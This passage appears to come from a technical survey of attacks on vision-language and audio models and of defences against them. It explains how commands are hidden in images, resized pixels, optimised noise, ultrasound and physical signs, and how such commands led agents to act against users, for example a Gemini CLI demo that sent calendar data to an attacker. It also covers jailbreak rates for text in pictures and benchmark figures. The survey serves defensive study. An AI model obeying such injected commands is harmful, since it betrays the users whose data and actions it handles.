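The false descriptions caused this damage even though the prompt warned every model that the text might contain errors. Qwen2-VL lost 35 points on photographs but only 3 on web pages, so performance on one task did not reliably predict performance on the other. The text preference ratio can also mislead, because it ignores answers that match neither the image nor the text. On photographs with false text, Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o had similar ratios, 29% and 27%, but Qwen2-VL lost far more accuracy.

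All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current products. The factors that changed the results are more likely to still apply. Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when it came before the picture. Models also tended to follow whichever source gave them the more confident answer when used alone, so false text should do the most harm when the picture is blurred or the question is hard. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, larger language models reduced the preference for false text from 85.5% to 67.6%, which is still a strong bias.

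Deng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the small share of training data that combines pictures and text. Suppose a model learns from $N$ text-only examples and $M$ examples with pictures. In their analysis, the upper limit on the model's expected error with pictures contains the term

$$\frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ reflects how badly the two kinds of data fit a single model. The corresponding term for text alone has $M$ on top instead of $N$. If 99% of the examples are text, the weight is 0.99 for pictures and 0.01 for text. The idea is plausible, but a higher upper limit doesn't mean that the actual error is higher, and the theorem doesn't address what a model does when its sources conflict.

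The same reasoning suggests that an audio language model might rely on a false transcript rather than the recording, since its language model also learned mostly from text. Deng and colleagues tested only pictures, so this remains a prediction.

Further training works much better than warnings. An instruction to focus on the image raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy with false descriptions from 28.7% to 34.3%. Training on 1,000 examples, including some with correct, false and irrelevant text, raised this accuracy to 71.3%. However, accuracy with correct descriptions fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, because the model made less use of text that would have helped. The gains were also much smaller on mathematical figures, which looked less like the training examples.

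### Accidents and attacks

Text and pictures often disagree without any attacker. A seller uploads the wrong photo, a map is out of date, or a search returns a page about a similar product. An honest mistake can give the model exactly the same input as an attack. In Deng's experiments, irrelevant Wikipedia passages did little harm, lowering Qwen2-VL's accuracy on photographs from 85.5% to 83.7% and leaving LLaVA-NeXT's unchanged. Passages that resembled the question but had nothing to do with the picture were more distracting. Ordinary search engines return such passages, so this kind of conflict will arise by accident in systems that retrieve documents.

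Risk estimates need to distinguish accidents from attacks. Suppose a model follows false captions on 10% of pictures, and 2% of captions are wrong by mistake. If the mistakes fall at random, only 0.2% of all answers will be wrong because of them. An attacker who can try out pictures and captions beforehand will use only combinations from the vulnerable 10%, and nearly every attempt will succeed. Most experiments report average accuracy, which is a fair guide to the harm from accidents but a much weaker guide to the harm from a careful attacker.

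### Changing how CLIP handles words

The first defences against misleading labels change CLIP itself. Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui proposed in 2023, keeps the weights fixed and learns one vector that goes before each class name. CLIP then compares the picture with "a photo of a [prefix] clock" instead of "a photo of a clock". In the simplified model from earlier, the prefix rotates the caption vectors so that the writing in the picture counts for less.

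PAINT, from Ilharco and colleagues in 2022, does change the weights. The developer trains a copy of CLIP on the problem and then mixes the two sets of weights,

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. A small $\lambda$ keeps more of CLIP's general ability, and a large one gives more protection.

CLIP's image encoder uses small units called attention heads to collect information from all the tiles of an image into one summary vector. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) explain in *Not What You Asked For* that a few heads in the later layers carry the written word into this summary. Dyslexify, by Hufe and colleagues (2026), finds those heads by experiment and switches them off, with no further training. This suits a system that never needs to read, such as one that classifies photographs of plants or skin lesions, but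 not one that has to read road signs.

None of these methods is easy to apply to commercial VLMs. Defense-Prefix needs a fixed list of class names, which an open-ended question doesn't have, and the other two need access to the model's weights.

### Replacing the suspicious text

Lu and colleagues wanted a defence that requires only sending pictures to a model and reading its answers. They first changed the misleading text in 600 attacked pictures and asked two VLMs the same questions about them. The models' average accuracy was 57.1% with the original attacks and 88.9% on clean pictures. The meaning of the words evidently mattered far more than their appearance. Blurring or rotating the text, changing its font, or making it fainter or smaller raised accuracy to only 64.6%, while deleting it, covering it or replacing it with something harmless or meaningless raised accuracy to 86.6%.

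A second experiment compared replacement words. Words that could answer the question had the most influence, especially if they were false. If the question is about the colour of a cloth, "green" on a nearby label can easily mislead the model, while an abstract word that describes nothing in view has almost no effect.

QuISE builds on these results in four steps:

1. The VLM reads the text in the picture, and a separate text detector locates it.
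2. The VLM picks out the text that might affect its answer to the current question.
3. The system makes two copies of the picture and replaces this text with different words in each, all irrelevant to both the question and the scene.
4. The VLM answers the question for both copies. If the two answers agree and are valid, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the answer for the original picture.

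The last step is meant to protect text that the model needs. If someone asks for the price on a tag, the copies show two unrelated words instead of the price, so the answers should differ or be unusable. The system then goes back to the original image. If someone asks the model to identify a clock with a note on it that reads "taxi", the model should answer "clock" for both copies.

The table shows results for 8,558 attacked pictures. "Errors corrected" is the share of attack-induced mistakes that the defence fixed, and "answers spoiled" is the share of answers that were correct under attack but became wrong with the defence. The inspection prompt, a method from Qraitem's group, instructs the VLM to look for suspicious text or logos before it answers.

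| Defence and model | Accuracy, attacked (%) | Accuracy, defended (%) | Errors corrected (%) | Answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix, OpenAI's CLIP | 40.5 | 55.7 | 39.3 | 3.2 |
| Dyslexify, an open version of CLIP | 37.2 | 64.8 | 57.9 | 1.9 |
| Inspection prompt, Qwen2.5-VL | 46.8 | 52.0 | 18.8 | 6.3 |
| QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL | 46.8 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 0.8 |
| Inspection prompt, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 71.9 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
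| QuISE, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 85.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 |

QuISE can be compared only loosely with the two CLIP defences, because they protect different models. The comparison with the inspection prompt is fair, and QuISE clearly does better. On the tailored attacks, QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 17.1% to 63.7%, though more than a third of the answers were still wrong.

QuISE lowers scores on questions that require reading text in the picture. On two sets of such questions, with no attack in any picture, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its usual score. Requiring the two edited copies to agree evidently doesn't prevent every mistake. For example, both copies might hide the name on a laptop, and the model might guess the same wrong brand from its shape both times. With a single edited copy and no agreement rule, the model kept only 40% of its score. With three copies required to agree, it kept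 83%, but slightly fewer errors were corrected. Deleting the text was a little more effective against attacks than QuISE, but the models kept 37 to 42 percentage points less of their reading performance.

On questions that don't depend on text, QuISE never turned a right answer into a wrong one in 9,006 answers about aircraft, food and everyday objects. It needs at least two extra answers per question, and it also has to find and replace the text. All the attacks in these tests predate QuISE, so the results don't cover attackers who design text to get past the first two steps.

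### Checking for contradictions

Another defence is to compare the information from each source. The system could describe the picture without seeing the caption, then list the claims in the caption and look for conflicts. If it read the caption first, it might describe the caption instead of the picture. For text inside the picture, the system could answer once with the text visible and once with it covered. SCAM suggests that this would expose many simple attacks, since the smaller LLaVA models were right at least 97% of the time with the word painted over and only about 58% with it visible.

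A contradiction between modalities, like one between two sensors, doesn't show which source is false. Most contradictions will also have innocent causes. Suppose a shopping site has 100,000 listings, 100 of them deliberately false, and a check catches 95 of those but also flags 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 2,093 listings, and fewer than 5% of them will be attacks. The site has time to send them all to a person or ask the sellers for another photo, but a moving car doesn't have time for similar checks.

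False content that fits the picture is a harder problem. Let $C$ be the caption's claim and $x$ the picture. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true after seeing the picture are

$$\frac{P(C \mid x)}{P(\text{not } C \mid x)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \cdot \frac{P(x \mid C)}{P(x \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the picture supports or undermines the claim. For an apple with the caption "iPod" it is tiny, because photographs of iPods hardly ever look like that. For a jar of salt with the caption "sugar" it is about 1, because the photograph would look the same either way. The picture then doesn't change the odds, and even a very good model can't tell that the caption is false by comparing the two. The same is true of a false price, date or list of ingredients. An attacker who chooses both the picture and the text can make them agree, and noise can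 make them appear to agree when they don't.

Only evidence from outside the attacker's control can change those odds. If a phishing page copies a bank's logo and also names the bank in its code, the logo and code agree, and a model that identifies the brand as the bank's is correct. The system can detect the fake by comparing the page's web address with the bank's real one.

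## Instructions hidden in images and sound

Unlike a false label, a command hidden in an image can work even when the model understands the image correctly. Suppose someone asks an assistant to add up a scanned invoice, and small print at the bottom of the page tells the reader to e-mail the customer's bank statements to a stranger. If the assistant reads the small print and calculates the total correctly but then sends the statements, its error is obeying whoever wrote the small print instead of the user.

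Better perception can make this attack easier. A model that reads well may recognise that a note on a clock is only a note, but it will also pick up small print that a weaker model would miss. Poor reading seems to have protected some early VLMs. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two open models tested, LLaVA and PandaGPT, didn't follow written instructions added to pictures.

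The same team also distinguishes injection from jailbreaking by who the victim is. In a jailbreak the user attacks the model, whereas in an injection a third party supplies the picture or sound and the victim is an honest user. An injection can work even if the model has no internet access, because a user can save a picture from an e-mail and upload it.

### How the author of a text gets lost

A VLM such as LLaVA turns everything it receives into one sequence of vectors. Leaving out some details, its answer is

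$$Y = g\big(T(s) \,\|\, E(x) \,\|\, T(q)\big)$$

where $s$ stands for the developer's standing instructions, $x$ for the picture and $q$ for the user's request. $T$ turns words into vectors, $E$ does the same for the picture, and the double bar places one list of vectors after another. The language model $g$ then computes each word of the answer from the whole sequence. At every layer it forms weighted sums

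$$\sum_i a_i v_i$$

in which $v_i$ carries the content of position $i$ and $a_i$ is the weight that position receives. The model learned from its training data how to set these weights. Nothing in the sum itself guarantees that the user's words count for more than words in the picture.

Developers insert markers that show where the user's turn begins, and a model can probably tell picture vectors from word vectors, but it can't use either to work out who wrote the text in a picture. A user might photograph their own shopping list and want the model to follow it, or photograph a stranger's poster and want a translation. Both pictures arrive as image vectors in the user's turn.

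Screenshots lose even more information. A browser keeps track of which website supplied each part of a page, but a screenshot merges an advert, a private message and the browser's own buttons into one grid of pixels. An agent that works from screenshots has to infer who wrote each part from how it looks, and attackers control how their own text looks.

### Three ways to carry a command in a picture

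The simplest method is to write the instruction as legible text. An attacker can also hide text so that it appears only after the system resizes the picture, or optimise noise to have the effect of an instruction. The table below compares these methods. A "text reader" is software that turns pictures of writing into characters.

| Carrier | Can a person read it? | Can a text reader find it? | What the attacker needs |
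|---|---|---|---|
| Legible text | Yes, if they look closely | Yes | A way to put words in the picture |
| Text that appears after resizing | Only in the resized copy | Only in the resized copy | Knowledge of how the system resizes pictures |
| Optimised noise | No, though they may notice the noise | No | The model's weights, in the 2023 demonstrations |

Resizing usually destroys an attack's fine detail, but it can also reveal a hidden message. Suppose a system shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who changes only the pixels that are kept controls the entire small picture by altering just 6.25% of the large one. More refined methods calculate each new pixel from several old ones but give some much more weight than others, which an attacker can also exploit.

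*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the firm's use of the method against commercial products. In one demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant. The text that appeared after resizing made the assistant send data from the user's calendar to an attacker's e-mail address. The assistant didn't ask for confirmation, because the default configuration for the connected service approved every action automatically.

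The firm also got the attack to work on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other systems. Vertex AI Studio, another Google product, showed the user the full-size picture while the model received the small one, so even a careful user would not have seen the hidden instructions. The demonstrations came without success rates, and an attacker must first work out each system's resizing method.

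Bagdasaryan and colleagues turned to noise after plain text had failed. They considered giving the picture the same vectors as a written command, but the image encoder and the text part of the model don't produce similar vectors. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole picture into one vector, the size that its language model uses for a single piece of a word. They therefore used the output attack described earlier, and searched for noise that would make the model write a chosen text $w$ when a user asked about the picture. The effect then lasts because a chatbot rereads the conversation before each answer:

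$$y_1 = F(x+\delta,\, q_1) = w, \qquad y_2 = F(x+\delta,\, q_1,\, w,\, q_2)$$

If $w$ contains an instruction, that instruction appears in the model's first reply $y_1$, and the model tends to follow it when answering the next question $q_2$. LLaVA kept following an instruction to talk like a pirate, and in another conversation it described a picture correctly while following an instruction to mention a certain word. The same search, applied to a sound recording, made PandaGPT produce a phishing message.

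The instruction is unreadable in the image noise, but it appears in plain words in the model's first reply, where the user or an output filter could detect it. The experiments also favoured the attacker, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the weights of both models and set no limit on the strength of the noise. They reported examples but no success rates. Noise that controls a model's behaviour has transferred poorly between VLMs, so it currently seems the least practical of the three carriers for attacking a commercial model.

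### Whether pictures get past safety training

A common claim is that text in a picture evades safety training better than typed text, because refusal training has mostly used typed requests. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tested this with 1,000 harmful prompts. They gave four models each prompt as typed text and as black text on a white 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture, in twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. The three commercial models ran with the provider's guardrails off, so their results reflect the models' own training. The table gives success rates in per cent.

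| Model | Typed text | Picture, 6-pixel type | Picture, 10-pixel type | Picture, best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 1.2 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9 | 23.9 | 43.1 | 48.2 |

Typed text did better on all four models, by a factor of nearly five on GPT-4o and two on Claude. The difference on Qwen3-VL is tiny, but 48.2% is the highest of twelve results. When Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the same font size again, as the baseline for another experiment, Qwen3-VL's rate was 43.4%, so differences of a few points between font sizes may be due to chance.

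The gap also depends on the type of prompt. The collection included 229 prompts made with GCG, a method that optimises strings of characters against language models. On GPT-4o, these succeeded 76.4% of the time when typed and 4.9% as pictures, which accounts for more than half of the model's overall gap, possibly because the image encoder doesn't preserve the exact characters. But on Qwen3-VL the same prompts succeeded about as often in pictures (72.9%) as in text (71.6%), so GPT-4o may also treat text in pictures differently. The 582 ordinary jailbreak prompts also succeeded less often as pictures, with rates falling from 42.8% to 21.0% on Claude and from 10.1% to 2.2% on GPT-4o.

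These results refute the general claim for the models and prompts tested. They do not rule out the narrower claim that a picture can get past a separate filter that checks only typed text, because the experiment had no such filter. Pictures may also help more with blunt requests that a model would refuse if someone typed them. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite FigStep, an earlier method that put harmful requests into pictures and succeeded 82.5% of the time on six open models. Their own prompts already contained tricks designed for text, so the picture could add less.

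The study also doesn't measure injection by a third party. In the typed part of each request, the user told the model to follow the instructions in the picture, so the model had permission to obey them. The test covered only whether the model would refuse harmful content. A model could do well on it and still obey a harmless-sounding command from a third party, such as an order to forward a document.

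The font sizes help to estimate how large the text of an injected command must be. Success rose steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and then levelled off, which suggests that the models could read text from about 10 pixels upwards. When a picture fills the width of a 7 cm phone screen, text of that size in it is less than a millimetre high, so a person could easily overlook a command that the model can read.

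Making the text harder to read lowered the attack's success rate. Heavy blur cut it from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral, but would also degrade ordinary documents. Rotating the image by 30 degrees halved the rate on Mistral and left it unchanged on GPT-4o. The paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation, but its figures show a drop from 18.0% to 8.3%, proportionally slightly larger than Mistral's.

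Balakrishnan and colleagues also used two embedding models to measure the distance between each picture's vector and the vector of the same text. Across the font sizes, success rates were higher when the distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. The distance seems to mainly measure legibility. It can help predict which version of a picture will work best on a given model, but not which model will refuse, since the same pictures with 20-pixel text succeeded about 74% of the time on Mistral and less than 8% on GPT-4o.

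### Commands in sound

An audio model that listens to its user also picks up other people speaking nearby. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed a second, malicious command into recordings of a user's request. They tested 11 models with ten ways of disguising the command and recorded which simulated tools each model tried to use.

Spoken instructions can be hidden in ways similar to those used in pictures. Speech in a foreign language is like small print, since the user can hear it but may not understand it. An ultrasonic command is like text that appears after an image is resized. Nobody can hear the command, but distortion in some microphones turns it into an ordinary speech signal before it reaches the model. The table gives the average success rate over the 11 models, in per cent, before and after Liu and colleagues added a defence called CADV.

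| Disguise | What a listener hears | No defence | With CADV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic carrier | Nothing | 81.6 | 34.0 |
| Foreign language | Speech they may not understand | 72.4 | 29.0 |
| Noise-like texture | A sound that resembles background noise | 49.0 | 6.2 |
| Whisper | Faint, unclear speech | 5.8 | 0.6 |

The ultrasound figures may not hold for real attacks, because this benchmark used software-generated recordings, whereas a real attack depends on the microphone. Liu and colleagues also played attacks aloud and found that the inaudible ones weakened more with distance than those that used foreign-language speech, dialect or altered speed.

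Gemini 3 Pro followed the malicious command most often, at an average rate of 69.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, at 27.0%. The lower rate doesn't make the smaller model safer in any useful sense, because it completed only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more sensitive to hidden commands because they perceive audio better. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed 93.5% of ordinary requests, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, but followed the malicious command only 45.1% of the time.

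CADV tries to recover information about where each voice came from, which is lost when the voices are mixed. It separates the recording into two voices, compares them and transcribes the weaker one. It blocks the request only if the weaker voice is loud enough, seems to belong to a different person and contains meaningful words. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, it worked better than two defences that only add warnings or reminders to the prompt, which take effect after the model has already received the mixed audio.

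The system doesn't need a sample of the user's voice, but it is less reliable where several people talk. It wrongly blocked none of 200 harmless requests with background noise from a public station, 14% with noise from a cafeteria and 35% with noise from a meeting. An attacker could also get past the speaker comparison by replaying or cloning the user's voice.

### What tests of agents measure

Agents that use a browser or a whole computer are the most tempting targets because they can act on a command. Anthropic points out on its page about prompt injection defences that an agent can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. The table shows results for several kinds of agent from the company's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. All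 figures are for models that reason before answering. The safeguards filter incoming content and, in the browser test, the agent's actions as well.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Claude Opus 5, no safeguards | Claude Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
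| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

An overall success rate can hide a serious weakness, because the successes may be concentrated in a few scenarios that a real attacker would look for. In the computer-use test without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. In the browser test, the successes came from only 11 scenarios, where more than 40% of attempts worked.

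A model that resists attacks in one test may not resist them in another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in only 0.82% of computer-use attempts without safeguards, but in 29.7% of browser attempts.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the last cell of the table, which shows zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios. That is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The result is also for the model and its safeguards combined. The article adds that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

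None of these figures separates commands in pictures from commands in text. Anthropic says the agent in the browser test encountered the attacks "via screenshots or page reads", meaning as pixels or as text, and the card combines both in one rate.

Comparing attacks on coding agents and computer-use agents is a rough substitute for comparing text and images directly, since coding agents work mostly with text and computer-use agents with what is on the screen. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that no attack succeeded in the coding test. On the screen interface, 17.8% of single attempts worked, and 78.6% of attacks had worked by the 200th attempt. For Opus 5, the success rates per attempt are almost the same in the two tests. The tests also differ in their tasks and tools, so neither result isolates the effect of images. A proper comparison would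 show an agent the same page with the same words, once as text and once as a screenshot.

Other developers have published less. Comparing safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's injection results only for connectors, which link the model to other services. Google published none for Gemini 3, and Meta used AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks. Comparisons between companies therefore depend on outside benchmarks.

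The security company Gray Swan worked with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers to build one such set of 1,130 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a screen. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against its own Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, so safeguards can't explain their lead. But the contestants who wrote the attacks had not aimed them at Opus 5, and results on fixed attacks are weak evidence about an attacker who adapts.

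Gray Swan has since started a public tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates aren't broken down by carrier either, but they show that the choice of model can matter a great deal to anyone building an agent without added protection.

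### Extracting and filtering the text

A system can run a text reader on every picture and pass the result to the filter that checks typed text, so that legible commands in pictures get the same check as typed ones. For text that appears after resizing, this works only if the text reader receives exactly the same copy as the model. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of resizing them, or at least showing the user the model's copy. A text reader does not help against optimised noise.

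After text is extracted, a filter must still decide which sentences are attacks. Web pages contain many harmless commands to click, subscribe or call a number. Whether a sentence is an attack depends on what the user asked for, so a filter that checks only the sentence will flag some harmless commands and miss some attacks.

The quality of the safeguards makes a large difference. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment against Claude Opus 4.5. The old safeguards barely lowered the attack success rate, from 8.0% without safeguards to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

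A filter also has to cover every route into the model. Anthropic's system card defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction in tool results, the content that an agent fetches during a task, and the company's filters inspect those results. In the Gemini demonstration, the user uploaded the picture, so a filter that inspected only tool results would have missed it.

### Ranking instructions by source

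Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's requests, while text in a web page or document counts only as information. Developers train the model on conflicts between these sources and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. If a user asks for a summary of a page that contains a command, the model may mention the command but should not carry it out.

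This can work for legible text and for text that appears after resizing, because the model reads the words and can learn that they came from a picture. It works less well when the user uploads the picture, because the picture then arrives in the user's turn. The model can't ignore all commands in uploaded pictures, because people ask assistants to follow a photographed recipe or fill in a form according to its printed directions.

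Noise is harder to defend against. The model learns the ranking during training and stores it in its weights, so an attacker who has those weights can test noise against the trained model until some produces the chosen reply despite the ranking. Training would probably make this search harder, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will fail.

Recent figures suggest that ranking instructions works better when direct instructions conflict than when commands arrive in outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the ranking and 97.13% of indirect ones. These figures don't separate attacks in images from attacks in text. The 2.87% failure rate for indirect attacks is more serious if an attacker can try repeatedly. In Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against GPT-5.6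 Sol rose from 3.1% with one attempt to 20.0% within 15 attempts.

### Limiting what the agent may do

Designers can also assume that some commands will get through and limit what those commands can do. For example, an agent might be able to read a user's mail, browse the web and send messages. Once it opens an unfamiliar web page or picture, ordinary code outside the model marks the session as exposed, and the agent then can't send a message without the user's approval. The rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it applies to legible text, resized text, noise and sound.

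When asking for approval, the system should show the actual recipient and contents of the message, because the agent's own description of the message may be part of the attack. Trail of Bits calls such secure design the strongest defence, and recommends that text in a picture never be able to start a sensitive action without explicit confirmation. In the calendar demonstration, a confirmation step would have given the user a chance to stop the theft.

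Browser agents can bypass the same-origin policy, a browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, a command on one page could make the agent read data from another site. The agent has the user's access to both sites, so it can read data that the page's own code can't. A stricter design would give the agent access only to the sites it needs for the current task.

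Such limits make an agent less useful. A browser agent is exposed as soon as it opens its first page, and a user who has to approve dozens of actions a day will soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's auto mode replaces some of these approvals with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions and works alongside the filter on incoming content. The company argues that an attack has to defeat both independently, but a single attack might fool both, as it might with two sensors.

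A developer can also divide the work between two models. The first model reads the page but has no access to private data or tools, and may return only a fixed kind of answer, such as a price or a date. The second acts on that answer and never sees the page. A command in the page can then falsify the price, but it can't make the second model send an e-mail. This works well for narrow tasks but not for open-ended ones, where the agent has to choose its next step based on what it sees.

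Limits on actions don't protect the user from a misleading answer. When the altered recording made PandaGPT produce a phishing message, the model only wrote text, so an approval step for tools would not have stopped it. An attacker can also misuse an action that the task requires. A shopping agent must be able to buy things, so a command in a product photo could cause it to choose the attacker's product, and the user might approve the purchase without noticing anything wrong.

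## Signs and written commands placed in real scenes

An attacker can give a hostile command to a robot or a pair of smart glasses by placing printed text where the camera will see it, such as on a sign, poster or shopping bag. Nobody has to upload an image, and the attacker needs access to the place but not to the device.

Writing also survives being printed and photographed much better than an optimised pattern does. If the process removes two thirds of every difference in brightness, noise of 4 levels out of 255 shrinks to about 1, while black letters still differ from white paper by 85. The exact values hardly matter either, since any model that reads well can still read a word that comes out tinted, dim or slightly blurred.

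Legibility depends mainly on how large the letters appear in the image. By the optics formula used earlier for patches, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, letters 3 cm high appear 12 pixels high at 2.5 metres and 6 pixels high at 5 metres. In the font-size tests, attacks worked well from about 10 pixels upwards, so a sign with these letters should work at 2.5 metres and probably not at 5. Letters 30 cm high would still appear 12 pixels high at 25 metres, so a maximum distance applies only to a particular sign.

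A model can also read a sign and ignore it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with DriveLM, a driving system the researchers ran on GPT-4o. Pedestrians were crossing while someone held up a one-word sign urging the car on, and DriveLM correctly decided to stop. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, DriveLM decided to drive on.

### How much the attacker has to know

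An attacker who can't predict which wording and colours will work has to search for them. Let $t$ be the text and $\phi$ its appearance, including colour, size and position. The general aim is

$$\max_{t,\,\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,q}\Big[S\big(F(g(x;\, t, \phi),\, q)\big)\Big]$$

where $g$ places the text in the camera picture $x$, $q$ is the user's question, $F$ is the model, and $S$ is 1 if the output serves the attacker and 0 if it doesn't. This is expectation over transformation again, with words in place of pixel values. The main published attacks differ in which pictures and questions they average over.

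*SceneTAP* (Yue Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses one picture and one known question. A VLM plans misleading text and chooses a place for it that suits the scene. The text still misled models after the researchers printed and photographed it. CHAI averages over several pictures of a scene because its attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will record. The attacker knows the task and the developer's standing instructions, and can test signs on the target model beforehand. For example, someone who owns a rooftop could paint a message on it for drones looking for a place to land.

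*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents PPIA, an attack designed for an attacker who knows only the assistant's name and can't query the target.

| | SceneTAP | CHAI | PPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | The picture and the question | The task, the standing instructions and the model's answers to trial signs | The assistant's name |
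| What the attacker wants | A wrong answer about the picture | A chosen decision | A chosen word in the reply |
| Systems tested | VLMs that answer questions | A landing drone, DriveLM, an aerial tracking system and a real robotic vehicle | Ten VLMs in two simulators, six of them also on a ground vehicle |
| Success rate | Printed text still misled models | Up to 72.8%, 81.8% and 95.5% in simulation, at least 87% at best on the vehicle | 16% to 98% in simulation, 80% to 98% on the vehicle |

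UC Santa Cruz's account of CHAI, *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026), says that prompt injection was "a purely digital phenomenon" before CHAI. This overstates the novelty, since SceneTAP had already used printed text, although that text misled models about a scene and did not give them commands.

Burbano and colleagues report that CHAI was up to ten times as effective as SceneTAP in some uses, and Ling and colleagues found that PPIA was also more effective than SceneTAP. Neither comparison is quite fair, because SceneTAP was designed to change the answer to one known question about one picture. The comparisons tested it on taking over a robot's decisions or on working without knowing the question.

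PPIA can't measure $S$, because its attacker never sees the target's answers. It uses legibility as a substitute. A language model writes about 100 commands that address the assistant by name. Software pastes each one onto an ordinary object, such as a paper bag, at random positions, sizes and angles in a picture of the scene. A second model then tries to read the text back, and the attacker chooses the command with the lowest score on

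$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{b=1}^{\min(m,\,n)} \log p_j(w_b)$$

where $K$ is the number of trial pictures, $w_b$ is the command's word number $b$, $p_j(w_b)$ is the probability that the reading model gives it in picture $j$, and $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the command and of the text that the model read back. Finally, the attacker uses CLIP's attention to choose a prominent place that they can reach and may legally use.

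The score is a rough measure of legibility. It adds up the values for each word instead of averaging them, so if every word is equally easy to read, a 15-word command gets a score three times as high, and so worse, than a 5-word one. It also ignores any words at the end that the reading model missed. Even so, commands with lower scores generally succeeded more often. Placement mattered less in a real room, where the same bag had success rates of 70%, 82% and 87% in three places.

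Including the assistant's name in a written command seems to make the command more effective, but the evidence is a small trial with four models. Two of them followed a command to ignore other instructions. When the command applied only to an assistant with a particular name, all four followed it if the name was right, and none did if it was wrong. The result with the wrong name could simply mean that the models applied the condition correctly.

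Ling and colleagues report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation, but that range covers 47 of the 60 combinations of model, task and simulator. Claude 3.5 Haiku never exceeded 35%. The criterion for success is also generous, because any reply containing the target word counts, so a model that only quoted the sign in a warning to the user would count too.

### Smart glasses

People who wear smart glasses act on the model's answers themselves. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 VLMs on 600 digital pictures and on more than 200 photographs they took with Meta's smart glasses. Each printed command fitted a type of place, such as a staircase or an exit, and the attacker didn't know what the wearer would ask. A language model proposed commands of up to 15 words, and the researchers tried them on digital pictures before printing the best ones.

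Some commands were to refuse the task, give the wrong direction to an exit or say that a staircase was flat ground. Others were to produce an offensive word, a negative description of a person or a hostile account of an event. Another model judged the results by stricter rules than PPIA's. For example, a wrong direction counted as a success only if the answer didn't openly attribute it to the sign.

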